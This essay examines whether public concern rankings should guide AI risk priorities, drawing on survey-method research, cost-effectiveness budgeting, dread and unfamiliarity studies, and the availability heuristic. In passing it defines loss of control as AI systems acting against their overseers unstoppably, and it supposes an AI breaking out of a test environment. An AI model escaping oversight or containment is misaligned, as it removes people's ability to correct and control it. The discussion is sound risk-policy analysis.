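# Should public concern rankings shape which AI risks get priority?

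## What concern, risk and priority mean

A public concern ranking orders risks by how much a group of people say they worry about them. Pollsters have produced such rankings for crime, terrorism and pollution, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI), with risks ranging from job losses and fraud to systems that escape human control. Specialists also rank risks, usually by their estimated likelihood and severity. Campaigners, companies and officials cite both kinds of ranking when they argue about which AI risks deserve attention first.

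A government department or an AI laboratory's safety team with a fixed budget may have to choose which of ten risks to spend it on. A poll ranks one risk first, and an expert panel ranks a different one first. Choosing between the two lists requires knowing what each one measures, but the everyday words "concern", "risk" and "priority" can each refer to several different things.

### The terms

Concern is how much a person says a risk worries them. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the harm is, and perceived severity is how bad they think it would be if it happened. Salience is how important people think an issue is relative to all other public issues, so for AI the comparison includes rents and hospitals. Support for a policy means backing a particular measure, such as compulsory testing of new models. Priority is how strong a claim a risk has to additional money, attention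 or legal force.

A voter can rank the same AI risk high on one question and low on another without contradicting herself. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. She might put her worry about it at eight out of ten and its severity at the top of any scale, yet think it has a one in fifty chance of happening in her lifetime. She might name the cost of housing as the country's main problem and still support compulsory testing of AI systems, which costs her nothing. If asked where the next million should go, she might choose protecting children from harmful chatbots, because she thinks officials would know how to do that.

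The same spread appears in real surveys. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper meant to help campaigners mobilise the public, reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control. It also reports that the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely, ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and broadly favours strong regulation. A campaigner could accurately quote the 60% to argue that the public wants action on extinction, while an opponent could just as accurately quote AI's low place among national problems to argue that nobody cares.

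Few researchers have asked the same population about worry, harm and spending separately. The political scientist Friedman did so in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, surveying 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. Terrorism ranked 2nd for worry and 3rd for government spending, but 51st for the number of deaths respondents thought it caused. Nuclear war ranked 1st for the federal government's responsibility to reduce it, but 21st for spending. Treating the worry ranking as an estimate of danger, or the responsibility ranking as a list of spending priorities, would therefore misrepresent respondents' views.

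Some of Friedman's comparisons concerned total federal spending and others concerned an extra $1 billion, which is closer to priority as defined here. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.95 across the 100 risks. Friedman concludes that people do not favour spending on small risks merely because they think large existing programmes keep those risks small. Respondents may also have given little thought to the difference between total and additional spending, in which case polls may be a poor way to find out how people want new money spent.

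### Ways of asking

On a rating scale, respondents judge each risk separately, for example from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", so they can call everything a top concern. Off and Trastulli (2025), in *Who prioritises what*, used ratings of high, medium or low priority for 12 issues in six Western European countries. Only five respondents gave all 12 issues the same rating. A more common problem, according to earlier research they cite, is that people hesitate to call an issue low priority even when they care little about it. Ratings do provide an answer from every person on every item. Off and Trastulli also used a long-running German survey with the question "How concerned are you about the following issues?" They treated the answers as a measure of priority, but acknowledged that the wording may mix priority with dislike of the thing named. Many readers of AI polls also treat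 concern as a measure of priority, without acknowledging this problem.

Surveys that ask respondents to pick their top three risks force a choice, but they discard respondents' views on all the other risks. If every respondent considers a risk the fourth most worrying, it scores zero and ranks below a risk that one person in twenty puts first and everyone else dismisses.

The list of options also affects the answers. The Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it. When voters had to answer in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something that was not among the five options. Open questions let people raise issues the pollster forgot, but they favour whatever is already on people's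 minds. Closed questions remind people of risks they might not have recalled, but the order of the options can affect which ones they choose. People filling in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick items near the top, so pollsters shuffle the order.

The best-known open question asks for the most important problem facing the country. Researchers often treat the answers as a measure of salience, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that they combine two quantities. One is importance, the weight *b* that a person gives an issue. The other is how much of a problem the issue currently is, meaning the gap between what the person wants, *S*, and what they are getting, *Q*. In the simplest version, each issue scores

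*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the person names whichever issue scores highest. Suppose AI has a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 3, for a score of 0.6, while the economy has a weight of 0.3 and a gap of 1, for a score of 0.3. The person names AI. A recession then widens the economic gap to 4, the economy scores 1.2, and the person names the economy, although nothing about their view of AI has moved. Good Authority, a political science website, makes the same point about crises that push other issues off voters' minds for a time. Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question hardly helps: in British data, Jennings and Wlezien found that the two versions draw strikingly similar answers.

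Changing the place and period a question asks about has a much larger effect. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four versions of a question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). With the traditional version, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When the question asked about the world instead of the country, the figures were 32% and 7%, and when it asked about the world in the future, they were 21% and 14%. The order reversed when it asked what would be the most serious problem for the world if nobody acted to stop it, with 10% naming the economy and 25% the environment. A telephone survey two months later found nearly the same reversal.

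The last version asks people to imagine that nobody acts, which favours slow, preventable threats, so it has no better claim to neutrality. But the gravest AI risks are also global and mostly in the future. If few people name AI when asked the traditional question, that is therefore weak evidence that they would leave those risks unaddressed.

In a pairwise comparison, respondents see two risks at a time and choose which is greater on a stated quality. Friedman gave each respondent four blocks of 15 pairs, with each block covering a single quality, such as unfairness to victims or number of deaths. A risk's score is the share of its comparisons with randomly chosen other risks in which respondents chose it as the greater. Respondents cannot declare a tie or call everything urgent, but the researcher learns little about any one person's full ordering and nothing about absolute levels. For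 example, respondents could correctly order all 100 risks by deaths and still believe that each kills ten times as many people as it does.

In MaxDiff, which academics also call best-worst scaling, respondents pick the strongest and weakest items in a small set and repeat this over many sets. With four items in a set, those two choices show which item ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs. Louviere's *Introduction and overview of the book* dates the method to 1987 and its first published use to a 1992 study of public concern about food safety. The study found little concern, and Louviere says this finding helped avert an expensive public advertising campaign to reassure people about their food.

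MaxDiff scores are relative as well. Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, notes that respondents cannot indicate that all the items matter, or that none do. The scores also depend on which quality the researcher asks about. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was most and which least compelling. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, came last of six themes, behind jobs and children. This ranking measures how persuasive the messages were, and people can worry about a danger without finding a message about it compelling.

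Another problem with forced choice is that a risk's score depends on which other risks are on the list. Suppose three people worry most about fraud, then job losses, then biased hiring software, while two others worry most about job losses, then biased hiring, then fraud. If each person compares every pair, job losses win 7 of their 10 comparisons and fraud wins 6 of its 10, so job losses rank first. If biased hiring is removed from the list, fraud beats job losses by three votes to two. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* connects this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short set of reasonable conditions. One of those conditions is that removing an item should not change the order of the others.

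A risk's rank also depends on how the list divides the risks. Hammitt gives the example of air pollution, which might rank high as a single entry, while some of its components would rank low if listed separately. An AI poll could split "misinformation" into five entries or keep it as one, and no principle determines how many there should be. Rankings by experts have the same problem.

A ranking also leaves out the concern distribution, which is the share of a group that names each risk or the spread of the group's ratings. Shares of 35%, 33% and 32% produce the same ranking as shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, but only the second set gives a budget officer much guidance.

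### Why the larger risk may deserve less money

An expert risk assessment is a specialist estimate of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. When both are expressed as numbers, analysts usually multiply them to get an expected loss.

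Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts estimate a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on the national power grid, which would cause $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. They also estimate a 20% chance each year of a mass fraud using cloned voices, which would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.20 × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. The grid attack is therefore five times as large a risk.

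A department now has $30 million in new funding. Grid operators have already bought the cheap protections, and further ones achieve little. Banks have barely started to address voice fraud. The table shows how much expected yearly loss each additional $10 million would avert.

| New spending on the risk | Grid attack | Voice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| Second $10 million | $11 million | $20 million |
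| Third $10 million | $10 million | $8 million |

The best plan spends $20 million on voice fraud and $10 million on the grid, even though the grid is the larger risk, and averts $82 million a year. Dividing the budget in proportion to the size of the risks would put $25 million into the grid and $5 million into fraud, and would avert about $53 million. Spending everything on the grid would avert $33 million.

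The size of a risk still matters, because a small cut in a large risk can be worth a lot. If engineers found a $10 million measure that lowered the chance of a grid attack from 2% to 1.8%, it would avert $100 million a year in expected losses and rank first. A risk's priority depends on both its size and how much the next dollar can reduce it.

Hammitt made the general argument for environmental regulators, using three hypothetical risks. Risk A is the largest, then B, then C, but a small addition to the budget should go to C first, then A, then B, because an extra dollar reduces C the most and B the least. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction*, used simple simulations to measure the loss from ignoring this. Budgets that followed formulas such as probability times impact could achieve as little as 60% of the best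 possible risk reduction for the money. Those that followed an index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except when the budget was smallest.

That index requires figures for what each measure costs and how well it works, which are harder to get than estimates of a risk's size. Hammitt accepts ranking by size as a shortcut where the largest risks are also the ones that can be reduced most per dollar. It is often unknown whether that holds for AI, since many safeguards are too new for anyone to have measured how much harm they prevent.

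Polls have this problem too. Friedman argues that researchers can hardly separate a voter's view of what is cost-effective from the voter's priorities, because calling something "effective" already involves a view of what is worth achieving. Answers to a spending poll therefore mix respondents' guesses about what works with their values.

### Three positions

One view is that AI risk priorities should follow public concern. On this view, the people who bear the harms and pay for the protection should decide which harms matter most, and their concern may reflect considerations that probability times severity leaves out. Friedman's respondents wanted money spent on terrorism even though they ranked it in the middle of the list for deaths. They judged it exceptionally unfair to its victims and thought government had a special duty to prevent it. The case for following public concern is weaker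 if that concern rests on mistakes about how large the harms are, for instance because people judge a harm to be common when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). It is also weaker if rankings change with question wording as much as Yeager and colleagues found.

People who favour following expert estimates reply that a budget is meant to reduce harm, and that public worry is a poor guide to where the harm lies. Their position depends on experts being able to estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. They also have to defend the value judgements in those estimates, such as how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one death, and whether it matters that the victims had no choice.

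The remaining position combines the two. Hammitt would have experts rank possible actions when the aim is to get the most risk reduction for the money, but says elected representatives, interest groups and ordinary citizens have to take part when the aim is political agreement. Other proposals use both in one procedure. In deliberative risk ranking, lay groups study expert summaries of the risks, discuss them and then rank the risks themselves. Any combination still needs a rule for cases where citizens understand the expert estimates but want the money spent elsewhere.

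## Rating studies of dread and unfamiliarity

Friedman's respondents ranked terrorism far higher by worry than by deaths. Psychologists have studied such gaps since the 1970s, using an approach called the psychometric paradigm. They ask people to rate many hazards on a fixed list of qualities, such as how new a hazard is or how much control people have over it, and use statistics to find which qualities go with high ratings of risk.

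This research grew out of a disagreement with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who tried in 1969 to work out from historical records how much risk society accepts. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr concluded that the public tolerates roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues doubted that assumption, so in 1978 they asked people directly how much risk they considered acceptable.

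### From ratings to a map

Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. The list had 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to swimming and food colouring. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with the same list and nearly all the original wording, and analysed answers from 75 Americans.

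Some participants judged each item's risk of death. They put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Others scored the benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

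- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged these ratings across people, which left a table with 30 rows for the hazards and nine columns for the qualities. In the 2013 data, nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread and 5.97 for killing in large numbers, while bicycles averaged 1.61 and 2.33. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Factor analysis uses those correlations to replace the nine columns with a few underlying scores, or factors. With two factors, the model for hazard *h* and quality *j* is

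*z<sub>hj</sub>* = *a<sub>j</sub>F<sub>h</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>G<sub>h</sub>* + *e<sub>hj</sub>*

Here *z* is the hazard's average rating on a standardised scale, *F* and *G* are its scores on the two factors, and *e* is the part of the rating that the factors don't explain. The loadings, *a* and *b*, are the correlations between the quality and each factor, and squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the factor accounts for. In 2013 the dread scale had loadings of 0.90 and −0.20, so the two factors accounted for 0.81 + 0.04, or 85%, of the variance in dread among the 30 hazards. Across all nine qualities they accounted for 84%, compared with 80% in 1978.

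Each hazard can be plotted on a map with two axes, dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and, to a lesser extent, as involuntary. It scores high on unknown risk when they see it as new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. Commercial aviation scores high on dread, and food colouring scores high on unknown risk.

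The two clusters were less distinct in 1978, when dread and catastrophic potential correlated about equally with both, and lack of control was grouped with unfamiliarity. Later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an overview in *Science*, grouped lack of control with dread, along with an unfair division of risks and benefits. Slovic and colleagues had also extended the method to 18 qualities and a much longer list of hazards, from trampolines to radioactive waste and DNA technology.

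Dread predicts perceived risk better than unfamiliarity does. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the two factors together explained 60% of the variation in average risk scores across 30 hazards. Higher dread went with higher perceived risk, but unfamiliar hazards got lower risk scores than well-known ones. When they used the nine individual qualities as predictors instead of the two factors, newness was associated with higher perceived risk, though estimates from nine overlapping qualities and 30 hazards are unstable. Neither result supports the common claim that people simply fear whatever is new.

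The 1978 and 2013 risk rankings correlated at 0.83, so the order of the hazards changed little in 35 years. In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013, it had dropped to 10th of 30 on unknown risk but still scored very high on dread. People can apparently become more familiar with a technology without dreading it any less.

### Where experts and lay people placed nuclear power

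In *Rating the risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how three lay groups and a group of experts judged the risk of the same 30 items. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The table gives the rank of some of the items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Item | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
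|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The groups largely agreed about cars, guns and cigarettes. The lay groups disagreed with the experts about nuclear power, and also with one another, since the Active Club ranked it seven places lower than the other two lay groups did.

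The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that *Rating the Risks* concludes the experts treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Their ratings had no relation to any of the nine qualities. The lay ratings were only moderately related to the death estimates. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from four other judgements these people made: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

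When Slovic and colleagues asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, the answers were fairly close to the technical estimates. So a League of Women Voters member who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk was not necessarily claiming that it killed more people than cars did. She may have understood "risk" differently from the experts.

Many respondents also expected far more deaths than the official estimate. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. That figure was also a calculation, and *Rating the Risks* describes estimates for power plants as "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes". The high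 risk rating could reflect an exaggerated death toll, extra weight on catastrophe (which some scholars defend as a reasonable standard), or both, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

People may also treat an accident as evidence about future accidents. In one study by Slovic and colleagues, 21 women judged ten invented accidents. The number of deaths determined how much suffering they attributed to each accident, but how worried they would be and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a recurrence depended on how much it revealed about the hazard. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little about buses, whereas a partial reactor meltdown that kills one worker suggests that the operators do not fully understand their plant.

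In a second study, 78 students rated how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning signal for each of 30 hazards. These signal ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. So unfamiliarity matters a good deal to how people respond to an accident, though it does little to raise how risky they rate a hazard. Slovic and colleagues use this to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and higher costs throughout the industry. An AI system breaking out of a test environment could be a similar signal, even if it harmed nobody.

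### Benefits, feelings and the demand for safety

People who rate a risk as high do not always want it reduced. In 1978, participants wanted greater risk reductions for items they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two halves of the sample. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link in 2013. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, considered that risk about acceptable. They gave motor vehicles a lower score but wanted them to be between five and eight times safer. The 2013 answers also imply that skiing should be at least seven times safer, which suggests that a few extreme responses had a large effect in a small sample.

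Neither the 1978 nor the 2013 study found a relation between the average risk and average benefit ratings of the 30 items. Yet Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, say that research on technology commonly finds an inverse relation, in which people who see a technology as risky tend to see less benefit in it. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern within individuals' judgements can disappear when researchers average over people and compare very different hazards. Slovic and colleagues cite work by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted respondents into four types. "Polarized" respondents thought that beneficial activities had low risk, while "trade-off" respondents thought that some activities were both risky and highly beneficial. In a mixed group, these two patterns would partly cancel out.

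An inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is odd if people judge the two separately. Societies have little reason to keep a technology that is dangerous and nearly useless, so among technologies in use, the risky ones should if anything be more beneficial. Psychologists explain the pattern with the affect heuristic, the idea that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about a thing. Someone who likes a technology then rates its benefits high and its risks low. If so, good news about a technology's benefits should lower people's estimates of its risks, even if the news contains no information about risk.

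For AI, this would mean that a concern rating partly measures how much a person likes AI in general. If that feeling shifted every rating equally, it would change the level of concern but not the ranking. It would distort the ranking if it affected some ratings more than others, for example if dislike of technology companies made people rate job losses as worse but didn't change their rating of fraud.

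### What averaging hides

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the paradigm's most persistent critic. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, calls the psychometric model probably the leading contender in the field but says it explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data, meaning individual ratings before averaging. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, an essay in Times Higher Education, gives the same figure, and perhaps 15% for people's tolerance of risks or their demand for reducing them. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* attributes the model's apparent success to a "statistical illusion" created by using mean values.

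Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of perceived risk that dread explains. Suppose the differences between hazards on which everyone agrees have a variance of 1, and personal quirks add a variance of 4 to each individual's ratings. The shared part is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging over 95 people shrinks the personal part to 4/95, or about 0.04, so the shared part becomes 1/1.04, or 96%. If dread predicted the shared part perfectly, it would explain 20% of the variance in individual ratings but 96% of the variance in average ratings.

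Slovic and colleagues checked their data for this problem. Using ratings from the 95 lay people in their earlier studies, they tested, one hazard at a time, whether people who found the hazard more dreadful also found it riskier. The table compares the resulting correlations with those from the averaged data.

| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards, averaged data | Across people, mean of 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power | Across people, bicycles |
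|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Desire for risk reduction | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.68 corresponds to 46% of the variance and one of 0.19 to less than 4%. Slovic and colleagues call these results "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, and they give reasons to expect low figures. For instance, careless answers don't cancel out as they do in averages, and if everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people rate it riskier than others do. They also cite a study by Gardner and colleagues that sought out people with opposed views, from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. Among its 367 respondents, many of the relationships from the averaged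 studies appeared again.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging inflates the relationships. But they point out that most critics stopped averaging and also changed the question, from why one hazard seems riskier than another to why one person sees more risk than another. A researcher can keep the original question without averaging by examining each person's ratings of all the hazards separately. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors also explain differences among individuals better than researchers had thought.

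A concern ranking summarizes many people's answers, so averaged data are suitable for studying why one risk outranks another in a poll, but they give little basis for saying why a particular voter is worried. Even if dread "explains" most of perceived risk in averaged data, it doesn't follow that most worried people are reacting to dread.

Another objection, which Slovic and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers choose the qualities, so respondents can rate only what is on the form. People showed concern about harm to future generations in studies that asked about it, but nobody mentioned future generations when Earle and Lindell asked open questions about industrial sites. Johnson and Tversky asked people which hazards resembled each other and found that they grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard qualities were very different. Sjöberg found that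 adding "unnatural risk" to the model improved it considerably. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) also names tampering with nature as an important factor in whether people accept a technology, and one that the standard model omits.

The early samples were also small and unusual. The original researchers described League members as generally liberal and environmentally minded, and the 2013 participants were paid online workers who leaned Democratic. Fox-Glassman and Weber say that both studies were too small to compare the two maps statistically. The similar rank order in 1978 and 2013 is fairly good evidence that the broad pattern is stable among Americans like these, but the shifts of individual hazards on the map are less certain.

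### Where AI risks would fall

Researchers have applied the method to digital technology, though with altered scales. Elena and Johnson (2015), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Risk Perception of Cloud Computing Services*, asked 81 lay people in Britain about ten cloud services, such as online storage. They reported that dread and unknown risk together explained 46% of the variance in perceived risk, and that dread was much the stronger predictor. But their "dread" combined the probability of a security incident, the severity of its effects and worry about it. These come close to defining perceived risk, so we would expect them to predict it. The lay people rated online storage about as risky as USB drives and mobile phones, which hardly suggests dread in the original sense.

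Brauner and colleagues drew on the same tradition when they had 1,100 Germans judge statements about AI. But they asked about risk, benefit and likelihood rather than dread and familiarity, so their results cannot place AI risks on the 1978 map. The definitions of the nine qualities do allow a provisional placement, which a survey could test.

Fraud with cloned voices should score low on dread and fairly low on unknown risk. The technique is recent, but people have known about impersonation and theft for centuries. The loss comes quickly, criminals target victims one at a time, a careful person can hang up and call back, and the victim almost always survives. Loss of control over advanced AI systems is nearly the opposite on every quality. The people exposed have not chosen the risk and could do little to protect themselves, the harm lies in the future, specialists disagree about how it would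 happen, and in the worst versions it kills a great many people at once. Loss of control should therefore score close to where nuclear power did in 1978.

One technology can appear in both places because it can create several hazards, and the map plots each hazard separately. X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, but lay people in the 1970s judged X-rays more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded. If a survey lists only "artificial intelligence," respondents must choose one harm to think about or blend several, and their average rating could fit neither fraud nor loss of control.

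People may also become familiar with some AI risks faster than others. People who use a chatbot daily learn about wrong answers and privacy, but they get no experience of an AI system escaping human control. If attitudes to AI follow the course of attitudes to nuclear power, people will come to see the technology as a whole as less unknown but will still dread its worst outcomes.

Two features of the original method limit what it could reveal about AI. The 1978 instructions define risk as the risk of dying, and the severity scale measures how likely people think a mishap is to be fatal. Job losses, biased hiring software and mass surveillance would score low on it however much people minded them. The original lists also mixed very different hazards, such as skiing and pesticides. Slovic and colleagues said it was an open question whether the same two factors would appear in a list drawn from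 a single category, such as different kinds of railway accident. The same question applies to a list of only AI risks, which people might distinguish by who is to blame or who profits rather than by dread.

Even a well-designed survey of this kind could not show whether people worry too much about loss of control, because none of the nine scales covers how likely the event is. People could give the same dread ratings whether its chance was one in ten or one in ten million. High ratings for dread would still help predict which AI risks people call dangerous, and high ratings for both dread and unfamiliarity would suggest which incidents they will treat as warnings.

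## Experiments on whether people misjudge the size of risks

To test whether people misjudge risks, psychologists usually compare their judgments with the number of people each hazard kills per year, a figure that can be looked up. Ratings of dread can't be used for this because they have no correct answer. These experiments are a main source of the claim that public concern follows news coverage rather than harm.

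### Judging by what comes to mind

The best-known explanation for such mistakes is the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone might estimate how common divorce is in their town, for instance, by recalling divorces among their acquaintances. The heuristic usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

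In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and other lists reversed the sexes. One group wrote down all the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had contained more men or more women. Eighty picked the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group.

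The two groups differed by only one name, so the listeners were wrong about groups of almost equal size. The experiment shows which way memorable examples push a judgement, but not whether they could make a rare cause of death seem more common than one that kills a thousand times as many people.

### Estimating causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), using 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. Most people have little idea whether a plausible death toll would be in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands, so the researchers gave each student one true figure to start from. They told 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and 34 others that electrocution killed 1,000. The students then estimated yearly deaths from the other 40 causes. The table gives some of the average estimates,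 calculated as geometric means to limit the effect of extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual yearly deaths | Estimate, given motor vehicle figure | Estimate, given electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
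| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. As one explanation, Lichtenstein and colleagues consider anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust too little. Consistent with this, the students who had heard the larger starting figure gave higher estimates for most causes. Anchoring would push estimates of almost anything towards the middle, whether or not the examples were vivid.

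Vividness seems to matter more when two causes kill similar numbers of people. The researchers fitted a curve for the typical estimate at each true death toll. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were above the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it. The students thought floods killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed nine times as many.

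Later accounts often don't distinguish between these two errors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, lists cancer and homicide among the causes of death that people overestimated (*The Laws of Fear*, 2001). The students' estimates for both were far too low, and were high only relative to their estimates for other causes that killed about as many people. A student who put homicides at less than half their true number and diabetes deaths at a twentieth of theirs would overestimate homicide relative to diabetes while underestimating both.

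To see whether news coverage could explain the pattern, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in the newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. The more deaths it reported from a cause, the higher the students' estimates for that cause tended to be relative to the curve, with correlations of 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other.

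That is reasonable evidence for the availability heuristic, but it doesn't prove that newspapers cause the errors, since editors and readers may both find murder more interesting than diabetes. In a separate experiment that used pairs of causes of death, newspaper counts did not consistently predict errors. Better predictors included how often other students reported hearing of deaths from a cause and whether they knew someone who had died from it. College students also know few people at an age when strokes are common, so some of their errors may come from limited experience.

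Warning people that publicity and memorable cases distort their estimates did not help. People can know that the news exaggerates some dangers without knowing how many people die of diabetes. The researchers showed students 19 pairs of causes that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. About 54% of answers improved on the earlier average among students who also read an explanation of the distortions, compared with 52% among those who did not.

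### How a fear spreads

In these experiments people answered alone, but outside the laboratory they also hear what others believe. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe an "availability cascade", in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. They argue that this happens because people learn from what others appear to believe and adjust what they say in public to stay on good terms with others.

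Suppose a woman tells her neighbours that a chemical in the town's water made her child ill. Neighbours who know nothing about the chemical take her belief as evidence. Another neighbour doubts the story but keeps quiet, because arguing with the mother of a sick child would look callous. A reporter visits, hears only from worried people and prints their accounts. Readers then have a vivid case to recall when they wonder whether the water is safe, and some contact the council. The council's investigation leads to another news story.

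Small accidents can decide whether a cascade happens. Imagine 100 residents of a town who might complain about their water. One will complain regardless, another will complain once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. The first complaint prompts the second, and eventually all 100 complain. If the second resident is away that week, nobody joins the first, and the town appears unconcerned even though the water is just as dangerous. People can therefore become alarmed about a minor risk or ignore a serious one, depending on whether a cascade happens.

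Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to start cascades that will advance their aims. They accept that such campaigns sometimes benefit society, so a fear's spread through a cascade is not evidence that it was mistaken. Sunstein's later *Precautions against What?* (2005) uses the same process to help explain why different countries fear different things.

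The evidence for cascades comes mainly from case histories, which show that fears can spread this way but not how much cascades contribute to an ordinary concern ranking, especially when scholars pick cases where they think the public overreacted. An anonymous survey should also remove some of the social pressure, since the doubtful neighbour can give her real opinion, although it can't undo any influence others have already had on that opinion.

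### Ranking deaths and choosing priorities

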